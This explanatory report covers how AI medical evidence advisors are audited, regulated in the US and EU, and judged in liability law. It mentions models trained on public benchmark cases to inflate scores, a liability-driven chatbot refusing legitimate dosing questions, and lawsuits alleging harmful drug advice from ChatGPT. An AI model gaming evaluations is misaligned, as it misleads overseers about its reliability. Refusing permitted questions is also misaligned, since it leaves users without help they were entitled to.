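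Frequent updates also make these tools hard for researchers to evaluate. The NYU team replaced all three general models with newer versions during peer review. Within days of publication, Feng and colleagues were testing still newer versions of two of them. They could identify OpenEvidence only by the date they used it, because it had no version number. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* notes that its continuous updates make studies from different dates hard to compare. Feng and colleagues add that collecting new expert ratings after each update is expensive.

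A company can reduce reviewers' work by saving the audited questions and running them again on the new version. If only 120 of 3,000 answers change in substance, reviewers can concentrate on those. They must count a dropped warning as a change, and still check whether new research has made any unchanged answers wrong. If they find no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate is again about 0.1%, at least for the mix of questions in the original sample.

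Testing a new version on the saved questions works only if the developer has not trained it on them. For this reason, Wu and colleagues published only 30% of the NOHARM cases and kept the rest private. When they deliberately trained or prompted two models with the public cases, both models scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems they evaluated showed that pattern.

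Small changes, such as a new page layout, may not require a full audit. But an outsider cannot know whether a change was small unless the company discloses what changed. The search index can also affect the advice while the model stays the same, for instance if it gains a new trial or still includes a retracted one.

### Access for outside auditors

Companies largely control who can test their products and how. OpenEvidence provided an API for Real-POCQi, while the NYU team had to enter its questions by hand. Wu and colleagues had to ask several companies for API access. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician quoted by Spichak, says the field lacks a framework for continually comparing clinical tools with general models and with one another.

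Researchers can also make their work difficult to check. UpToDate complained that others could not reproduce the NYU sample, and Spichak reports that the team released its scoring criteria and example questions but not the full set. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, published their questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can have other physicians rate the same answers.

An outside auditor needs version numbers, notice of updates, and permission to publish unfavorable results. The auditor also needs to draw the sample from the company's complete records. If the company chooses the 3,000 answers, an auditor who finds no severe errors in them still can't conclude that severe errors are rare in the rest.

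## Which advisors regulators check, and on what terms

Companies can refuse an outside audit, but a regulator can demand evidence before a product goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this power over medical devices, but many evidence advisors for doctors probably don't count as devices. Their legal status depends mainly on whom the developer intends the software for and what that person can see, and very little on how often the advice is right.

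### The four US criteria

US law treats an AI system as a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a think tank in Washington. The FDA does not usually regulate AI for scheduling, billing or general wellness information. Helping someone choose between surgery and medication seems to fall within the definition. However, in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded decision support software that meets all of these criteria:

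1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

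The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. Small differences in design can determine whether a product is a device. An advisor that reads a radiologist's written report on a slipped disc is handling medical information, but one that reads the scan itself is a device. Similarly, a single blood glucose result counts as information, while a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a signal.

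A developer that judges its software to meet all four criteria can release it without asking the FDA, so a doctor using it cannot assume that any regulator has checked its error rate.

### What independent review requires

The FDA recommends that developers satisfy the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and what data they relied on. The software should also alert the doctor when patient information is missing.

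Two of the FDA's examples closely resemble evidence advisors. One is software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient by analyzing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The other ranks depression treatments in much the same way. The FDA considers the cancer software exempt and the depression software a device. The cancer software shows how it selected the studies, provides the full reports, summarizes the strength of each study, and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression software does not provide the full reports or identify the best matches.

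Either product could still rank the treatments wrongly, and the one exempt from regulation could be less reliable. Suppose an exempt advisor is wrong in 10% of its answers, and doctors who review its sources reject a fifth of the wrong ones. They will accept 80 wrong answers per 1,000. If a regulated advisor doesn't show the basis for its answers but is wrong only 3% of the time, doctors who accept all of them will accept 30 wrong answers per 1,000.

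There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. The FDA does not approve medical textbooks, and a doctor who can read the underlying trials can treat an AI summary much like a textbook chapter. The exemption also rewards developers for showing their sources, which makes other checks possible. Its weakness is that it assumes doctors will consult those sources.

### What changed in January 2026

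The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a version with a minor correction on January 29. The biggest change is that the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single option, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options, even when only one made medical sense.

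Law firms disagree about how much this changes. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes software that gives a single recommendation as now eligible for non-device status. Covington says that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the law but chosen not to enforce it in these cases. The wording of the guidance supports Covington's reading, so the FDA could reverse this choice without a change in the law.

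One of the FDA's new examples is software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. Software that does the same for back pain after an injury remains a device, because the patient may need immediate treatment.

Covington points out that the guidance does not define "clinically appropriate". The case of the woman with the slipped disc shows why a definition matters. If surgery and waiting are both reasonable for her, an advisor that gives her surgeon only one of them hides a choice that should depend on her priorities. Such an advisor arguably also falls outside the FDA's concession.

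The FDA also moved its concern about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. This changed little in practice. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can go unregulated, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours cannot. The agency has not said exactly how soon a decision must be needed to count as "time-critical."

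Automation bias moved to the fourth criterion as well. The FDA argues that the bias gets worse when decisions are urgent. Cooley objects that the agency's only citation for its concern is a 2004 aeronautics paper. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the medical studies described earlier give much stronger grounds for concern. They also suggest that the FDA puts too much weight on urgency, since physicians with over an hour for six written cases still followed wrong advice.

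### Three cases

| | Literature tool for doctors | Same tool offered to patients | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the maker intend a medical use? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Does it avoid analyzing images and signals? | Yes, if it reads only text | Yes, if it reads only text | Not if it interprets scans |
| Does it advise a health professional? | Yes | No | Often not |
| Can a professional review the basis? | Depends on what it shows | No professional is involved | Depends on the answer |
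| Likely status | Exempt if it shows enough | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules | Device only if the maker intends a medical use |

The literature tool for doctors has the best claim to exemption. The FDA's examples of exempt products include software that matches a patient's information to peer-reviewed publications. The exemption is less clear for a tool that writes its own conclusion, because the doctor also needs to know how it weighed the studies. According to Covington, the guidance does not address how medical chatbots for clinicians could meet the criteria.

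The same tool loses the exemption if the company offers it to patients, even if its answers stay the same. Congress wrote the third and fourth criteria for health professionals, and the FDA states that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The distinction makes sense because a list of trials does little to help someone who cannot judge them.

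Not all patient software that counts as a device faces FDA review. The FDA applies its existing digital health policies to this software, and under some of them it chooses not to enforce the rules for low-risk products. Covington notes that drafts of the earlier guidance included such a policy for some patient decision support, but the FDA dropped it from the 2022 version and did not restore it in 2026.

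General chatbots are the most difficult case because whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. A company can say that it sells a general assistant and that users should not rely on it for diagnosis or treatment. On that view, a woman who asks the chatbot about back surgery is using it in a way the company did not intend, just as she might use a search engine.

Even if a company disclaims a medical use, FDA regulations allow the agency to infer intent from a product's design and how the company distributes it. OpenAI lets US users connect their medical records to ChatGPT, which makes it harder to argue that health advice is an accidental use. But a feature that explains a record does not necessarily recommend treatment, and the FDA has not clearly distinguished the two for chatbots, so it is unclear how the rules apply to the products patients are most likely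 to use.

### Doctors who can review but don't

The law requires software to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, but it does not require evidence that they do. The FDA comes closest to asking for such evidence when it says that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design meets the fourth criterion.

One obstacle is the time it takes to check the many citations in a typical answer. The FDA recommends putting the most important information first to avoid overload. This should help with checking claims that are easy to look up, but not with finding omissions.

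A doctor's license is also a poor guide to whether the doctor can judge the evidence. The FDA's definition of a health professional includes dentists, pharmacists, social workers and technologists. The agency expects developers to specify which professionals should use a product and to make its information understandable to them, but a physician asking about an unfamiliar specialty may be little better than a well-informed patient at spotting a missing trial.

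A more demanding test would have intended users review a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations in the time they have at work. The developer would report how many errors the users caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected. A product that displays all its sources could still fail if users seldom opened them. The test would cost more than a review of the product's labeling, but it would measure whether professionals actually avoid relying primarily on the software.

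### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says on its page for the paper that it is not guidance and does not propose any change in policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

The FDA suggests assessing risk by both how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The examples below come from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies seek FDA clearance.

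| | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Software informs or directs | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Software acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The chest pain example shows that the FDA could consider software high-risk even if it only gives advice, as evidence advisors do. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive. A conversation can also start with general information and drift into instructions. Possible harms include sending too many people to the emergency room or too few.

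Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk because patients are less able to judge its reliability, and whether the same is true of software for generalists compared with specialists. Recognizing such differences would correct part of the weakness in the independent-review criterion, which makes no general distinction between generalists and specialists.

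The two axes do not determine which products the FDA will regulate. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency does not say which generative AI functions are devices. The agency also does not specify how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk.

### Testing competency

The FDA reasons that nobody can test open-ended software on every case it might handle. It proposes a competency-based approach modeled on how doctors qualify to practice, since they aren't tested on every case either. A developer would first test the finished product on benchmarks, then confirm its performance under more realistic conditions, using anything from past patient records to a prospective trial. The FDA says not every product would need a trial.

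Innolitics lists ten abilities that the benchmarks might cover, including recognizing emergencies, asking for missing facts, calculating doses and giving consistent answers. False confidence about contested or outdated information and refusing too many legitimate questions would both count as safety failures. None of the ten abilities directly covers finding the relevant studies or citing sources that support the advisor's claims. An advisor could therefore do well on the benchmarks and still make the errors most common in SciConBench.

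The FDA would require the graders of answers, whether human experts or language models, to be independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model. The AI judges in the NYU Langone study would not have met that standard, because they were the same general models being tested.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is released in return for closer monitoring afterward. A company might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favors this exchange, which would suit its clients. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

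Monitoring can detect problems that no pre-release test would reveal, but it is a good substitute for those tests only if the samples are large enough and the company discloses updates. A company that builds its product on another firm's model may not know when that model is updated. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it confidential files on their models' training, limitations and update commitments. Device companies could then refer to these files in their applications. But Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

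### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Much of the disagreement is about how to apply the two axes and who should do the checking.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples from many areas of medicine. It fears that small differences in how companies describe their products could lead to very different regulation. It also prefers testing specific tasks to judging general "competency", a word that might suggest the software has broad, humanlike ability. This objection to judging general competency is useful for evidence advisors, since one that summarizes drug trials well may do badly with questions about surgery.

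The Chamber also opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default. It contrasts a tool that provides information for a future appointment with one that tells a patient to change a medication immediately. That distinction depends on the appointment taking place. If someone uses the tool to decide whether to see a doctor at all, mistaken reassurance can keep them from seeing the professional who might have caught the error.

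Health care providers want developers to take responsibility for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The telehealth group ATA Action also wants manufacturers to be accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). It supports joint federal and state trials of new products, as well as plans that let a company agree on certain updates with the FDA in advance. Responsibility for safety and performance is a separate question from who should pay when a patient is harmed.

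Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors and regulate medical practice, while the FDA regulates devices, and software that prescribes drugs seems to fall under both. Covington expects formal FDA policy on generative AI could take several more months or even years.

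### Utah's staged approach

Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that a state-approved pilot lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

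The Nolla pilot has three stages of oversight, each looser than the last. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The physician can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it only in the first stage. In the later stages, the review protects that patient only if the physician finds the mistake soon enough to change the treatment, though the physician may also notice a pattern of mistakes that would harm future patients.

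The number of patients limits what each stage can show. If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be about 3%. If there are none in 500 cases, it could still be 0.6%. Adding another 500 cases would then take 25 weeks at a sample of 20 decisions a week.

Those limits may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause lasting harm, but they would be much too high for drugs in pregnancy or advice on surgery. For these decisions, a regulator could keep the same three stages but require far more cases before loosening oversight, and loosen it for one type of decision at a time.

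### The European rules

The European Union does not exempt software simply because a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for medical purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Whether a general chatbot counts as a device therefore depends on its intended use, as in the US. EU guidance excludes software that only stores or retrieves information, or that does not process it for the benefit of individual patients. A tool that answers general questions about research may fall outside the rules, but one that recommends treatment for a particular patient is probably covered.

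In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions belongs to at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. It belongs to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible decline in health. An independent organization must assess products in class IIa or higher before they are sold. An advisor that told a surgeon whether to operate on a slipped disc would probably belong to class IIb or higher. In the US, the same advisor might not need an assessment if it showed its sources.

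The EU's AI Act treats AI medical devices that need an independent assessment as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, and override or stop the system. Developers must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

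The mention of automation bias gives the problem more legal weight than it has in the US, where the FDA considers it mainly when deciding whether software is exempt. But awareness of the bias is a modest goal, since training did not prevent it in the trials described earlier. The duty to assign a competent overseer also does not apply to someone using an advisor privately.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 that the Act's high-risk duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices. If the EU adopts that proposal, the oversight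 duty may apply to evidence advisors only through later changes to the medical device rules.

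## Who is liable when the advice is wrong

Regulators act mostly before anyone is hurt. Liability law determines who pays after an injury, and the prospect of paying affects how companies build evidence advisors and how doctors use them.

Suppose a man with weak kidneys needs a blood thinner. His body clears the drug slowly, so he should take half the standard dose. An AI advisor recommends the standard dose, he takes it, and he has a serious bleed. Whom he can sue and what he has to prove depend on whether he or his doctor consulted the advisor.

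### When a doctor relied on the advice

If the doctor prescribed the dose that the advisor gave, the man's most obvious claim is negligence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patient in the US or Germany has to show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, breached it, and so caused his injury.

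The two sides usually argue mostly about breach, meaning whether the doctor fell short of the standard of care. That standard is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. If careful doctors check kidney function before prescribing this drug, a doctor who skipped the check was probably negligent, whatever the advisor recommended. The doctor has a better defense if few careful doctors would have known to check for the advisor's mistake. In the US, each side hires its own experts, and a jury typically decides which to believe. German courts appoint their own expert, whose opinion often decides the case.

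In a US court, the man also has to show that the wrong dose more likely than not caused his bleed, and people bleed on the right dose too. Suppose 5 in 100 patients like him bleed on the full dose and 2 in 100 bleed on half of it, which is the correct dose. Then the excess causes three of every five bleeds on the full dose, so there is a 60% chance that it caused his, and he can win. If 3 in 100 bleed on the half dose, the chance is only 40%, and he may lose even though the dose was plainly wrong. To win on statistics alone, he has to show that the error more than doubled his risk. He could still prove his case with other evidence, such as a blood test showing far too much of the drug.

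He could also sue the developer. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most US states apply, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. The developer could argue that it told doctors to adjust every dose for kidney function, and that this doctor didn't.

The learned intermediary doctrine applies mainly to claims about missing warnings, so it may not protect a developer whose software was badly designed. Courts created it for prescription drugs and devices, and its extension to software that meets the FDA's exemption criteria is untested. It also depends on a doctor being able to judge the product's risks for a particular patient, but in the trials with planted errors, doctors often missed an advisor's mistakes.

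### Blamed for following the advice or for ignoring it

A doctor can face a lawsuit for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this risk often puts pressure on doctors to follow unusual AI recommendations. Some legal scholars had expected it to discourage them from doing so, because courts favor standard care.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the chosen dose always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli and colleagues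 repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German physicians.

| Average rating (7 = most reasonable) | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
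| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 results, participants judged doctors about 1.2 points more leniently when the AI agreed with them, and about 0.7 points more leniently when they gave the standard dose. The patient was always harmed, so any doctor who followed the AI had followed bad advice. Participants therefore judged doctors more leniently for following bad advice than for rejecting good advice. The doctor who prescribed the blood thinner would probably benefit from this leniency, because the advisor recommended a standard dose.

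The US pattern held up three years later, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize, but by then the AI's agreement added only 0.4 points to the ratings. Both studies also excluded many participants, mostly for failing comprehension or attention checks. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who finished, though including them did not change the main results. Neither study had opposing experts or a jury that deliberated, and participants gave ratings rather than verdicts.

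A second study, by Baird and colleagues, used radiology cases and asked participants for something closer to a verdict. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a lawsuit over a missed brain bleed and 682 people read about one over a missed cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
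|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and misses a problem in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who overruled a correct AI was worse off than one who had no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong made no significant difference. Disclosing the AI's error rate helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case, but the effect in the cancer case was smaller and could be due to chance.

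These figures give a rough idea of the pressure on a doctor who wants only to avoid losing in court. Suppose the doctor would lose 50% of the time when following wrong advice caused harm, and 73% of the time when rejecting right advice caused harm. The safer legal choice is then to follow the AI whenever its chance of being right is above 41%, so the doctor would sometimes follow advice that was probably wrong.

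Reviewing a case both before and after seeing an AI's result can make a professional less likely to be found liable for disagreeing with it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study of 282 mock jurors, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In the case they considered, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist dismissed it. Nearly 75% of the jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. The share was 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the result.

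Reading twice takes longer, and Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time against its legal risk. A doctor asking about a dose could do the equivalent in seconds by writing down a dose before consulting the advisor. Nobody has tested whether jurors would view the doctor more favorably for doing so. Baird adds that when radiologists are afraid to disagree with AI, patients face unnecessary tests and worry.

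### When the patient used the advisor alone

If the man asked a chatbot and took tablets he already had at home, there is no doctor to sue and no learned intermediary. He has to show that the chatbot company is responsible for its software's advice. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company is liable for an injury caused by wrong health advice, but several people have sued OpenAI in California over such injuries.

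- In May 2026, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued over drug advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT recommended combining Xanax and kratom and suggested that he could add Benadryl.
- In July, Scott Winters of Florida alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.
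- In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The epilepsy case is closest to the man's because it concerns the dose of a prescribed drug. All three accounts are allegations. OpenAI responded to the Nelson family's suit by saying that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

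The Nelson family's claims include negligence, failure to warn and defective design. Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. This would help the man a great deal, because he knows nothing about how the company tested its model. But strict liability applies only to products, and companies argue that software is a service or a form of expression.

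*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot. The company argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida rejected part of that argument. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that the judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect was in its design. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as an extension of rulings on social media platforms.

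*Garcia* is a weak precedent, though. It was a ruling on whether the case could continue, and other courts do not have to follow it. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that the judge refused to let the company appeal early. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

The man's case could depend on whether the fault is in the chatbot's design or its content. If he argues that the chatbot gave the wrong number, his claim resembles one against a book. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of wild mushrooms, reasoning that the ideas in a book are not a product. If he argues that the chatbot gives doses without first asking about kidney disease, he is describing a design fault with an obvious and inexpensive fix. The conversation supports both arguments,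 so his lawyers will surely choose the second.

He could avoid the product question by claiming negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. His saved chat would show what the company's software told him. He would still have to prove that the company was careless, for instance that it knew of similar dosing errors and did nothing. He would also have to prove that it was reasonable to rely on a chatbot for a dose.

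The people suing over health advice also argue that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license. Whether it did is a separate question from whether the advice was wrong or caused the harm, and winning on the license claim might not be enough to get damages.

More rulings are coming soon. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Many of the suits against chatbot companies concern suicide and mental health, and complain about how a chatbot behaved over months. Those rulings may settle whether a chatbot is a product, but not who is responsible when a single answer gives the wrong dose.

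### Disclaimers, free speech and Section 230

According to scenarica's *the warning label*, OpenAI's response to Winters relied partly on its terms of service, which warn users not to treat ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance. A warning can help a company by making reliance on the advice look less reasonable and by weakening a claim that the company failed to warn.

A Georgia court gave such warnings real weight in May 2025, when it ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by a radio host, Mark Walters. But the only person who had read ChatGPT's false statement about Walters was a journalist who soon realized it was untrue, whereas the man with the blood thinner believed the advice and acted on it. US courts have also generally refused to let sellers use disclaimers to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would be a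 particularly poor defense if the product also gave a precise dose in milligrams and encouraged the user to share his medical records.

Companies have also argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The judge in *Garcia* declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. In October 2026, a widow suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University told a federal court that free speech cannot shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Even if a court accepts that chatbot output is speech, speakers can still be liable for some of what they say, as a doctor can be for telling a patient to take a dangerous dose.

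Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum on which a stranger recommends the wrong dose. A chatbot company has a weaker claim to this protection because its own model generated the answer. The company could argue that the model drew on other people's writing, which might persuade a court if the advisor merely quoted a web page. Higher courts have not yet settled whether Section 230 covers generated advice.

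Google faces a related case over false statements its AI allegedly made about the activist Robby Starbuck. In July 2026, it lost its bid to end the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). As in *Garcia*, the ruling lets a claim proceed but does not establish that the company is liable.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

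The EU's revised Product Liability Directive classifies software as a product, whether it runs on a person's device or in the cloud. US courts have not yet settled that question. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, although a substantially updated product can count as new.

If the man lives in the EU and used an advisor released in 2027, he has to prove that the product was defective, that he was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. But the directive makes this easier in several ways.

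1. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
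4. If the case is so technically complex that he would still have excessive difficulty proving a defect or causation, he only has to show that it is likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for his injury. If it built the advisor on another firm's model and that model was defective, he can sue the other firm too.

The delay to the EU's AI Act weakens the presumption about safety requirements, because a company cannot break the Act's duties for high-risk systems before they apply. The medical device rules already apply, so the presumption remains useful if the advisor counts as a medical device.

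The directive also leaves the distinction between products and information unresolved. Under its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column in which readers were advised to leave a horseradish poultice on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader injured her foot, but the court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong dose is also just inaccurate information. The man has a good reply, since the software generated the dose for him and failed to ask about his kidneys. No court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

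The European Commission also proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. If the man's doctor chose the dose, the man's negligence claim against the doctor still depends on national law, without the proposed presumptions.

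Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the Product Liability Directive into their own law. The German cabinet approved its bill in December 2025, which left parliament a year to pass it. A person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could. A patient might have to seek compensation from the state for any loss this didn't cover. Anyone with a claim should first check whether their country's law is in force.

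### What providers and developers want

In October 2026, health care providers told the FDA that developers should be accountable for the performance of generative AI devices. Their argument is strong where information is concerned, because a developer can test thousands of answers and trace an error to its cause, while a doctor sees one answer at a time. But a doctor could still be liable for ignoring a patient's kidney disease, even if the developer were fully responsible for testing.

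Clinicians seem willing to share liability under some conditions. LaRocco and colleagues asked their 136 prescribers who was responsible when an AI agent's prescription harmed a patient. In all four scenarios, respondents assigned more responsibility to organizations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) than to the clinician and the patient. The gap was smallest when the system had reported low confidence and sent the case to the clinician, who agreed with it. Respondents assigned the least responsibility to the patient, even though the patient had consented. One respondent wrote that providers who take on liability "should be compensated."

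Developers point to professional judgment and labeling. The doctor has the patient's kidney results, which the developer may not have, and the label can tell doctors what to check. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, drawing on both developers and health systems, makes a related point about regulation in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it.

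The doctor is better placed to prevent errors that come from a missing fact about the patient, and the developer to prevent those that come from misreading the research. A sensible rule would therefore base liability on which kind of error caused the injury. Applying it would require a record of the doctor's input, the advisor's answer, and the sources the advisor used.

### What each rule would reward

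If doctors bear most of the liability, developers and hospitals gain from having a doctor sign every recommendation, whether or not the doctor has time to check it. LaRocco and colleagues worry about this arrangement, in which the AI acts and the clinician takes the blame. The learned intermediary doctrine could make the problem worse if a nominal reviewer were enough to protect the developer. Courts could reduce it by asking how long the doctor had and what the screen showed, instead of only whether someone clicked "approve".

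Strict liability would encourage developers to test their products, because a company that finds a dosing error before release avoids paying for it later. It could also encourage them to have their products refuse to answer. Suppose a free chatbot answers a million dosing questions a year and earns its developer $10 million. It is wrong 1,000 times, each error causes an average of $50,000 in injuries, and each right answer is worth $100 to the person who asked. Users gain about $100 million and lose $50 million, so the service does more good than harm. But if the company has to pay for the injuries, it loses $40 million a year and will stop answering. The law would make the company pay for its mistakes without compensating it for the benefit to users, and the people it could have helped seldom have a claim if it declines to answer.

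The sums are invented. A company that sells to hospitals can charge for some of the benefit, and it might find it cheaper to ask about kidney disease than to refuse. The danger of defensive refusal is greatest for free products used by people with no doctor to ask.

If disclaimers were a complete defense, companies would have little legal reason to do more than issue them, since a warning costs almost nothing and testing is expensive. Specific warnings deserve more credit than general ones, because a warning such as "This dose assumes normal kidney function" could have prevented the man's bleed.

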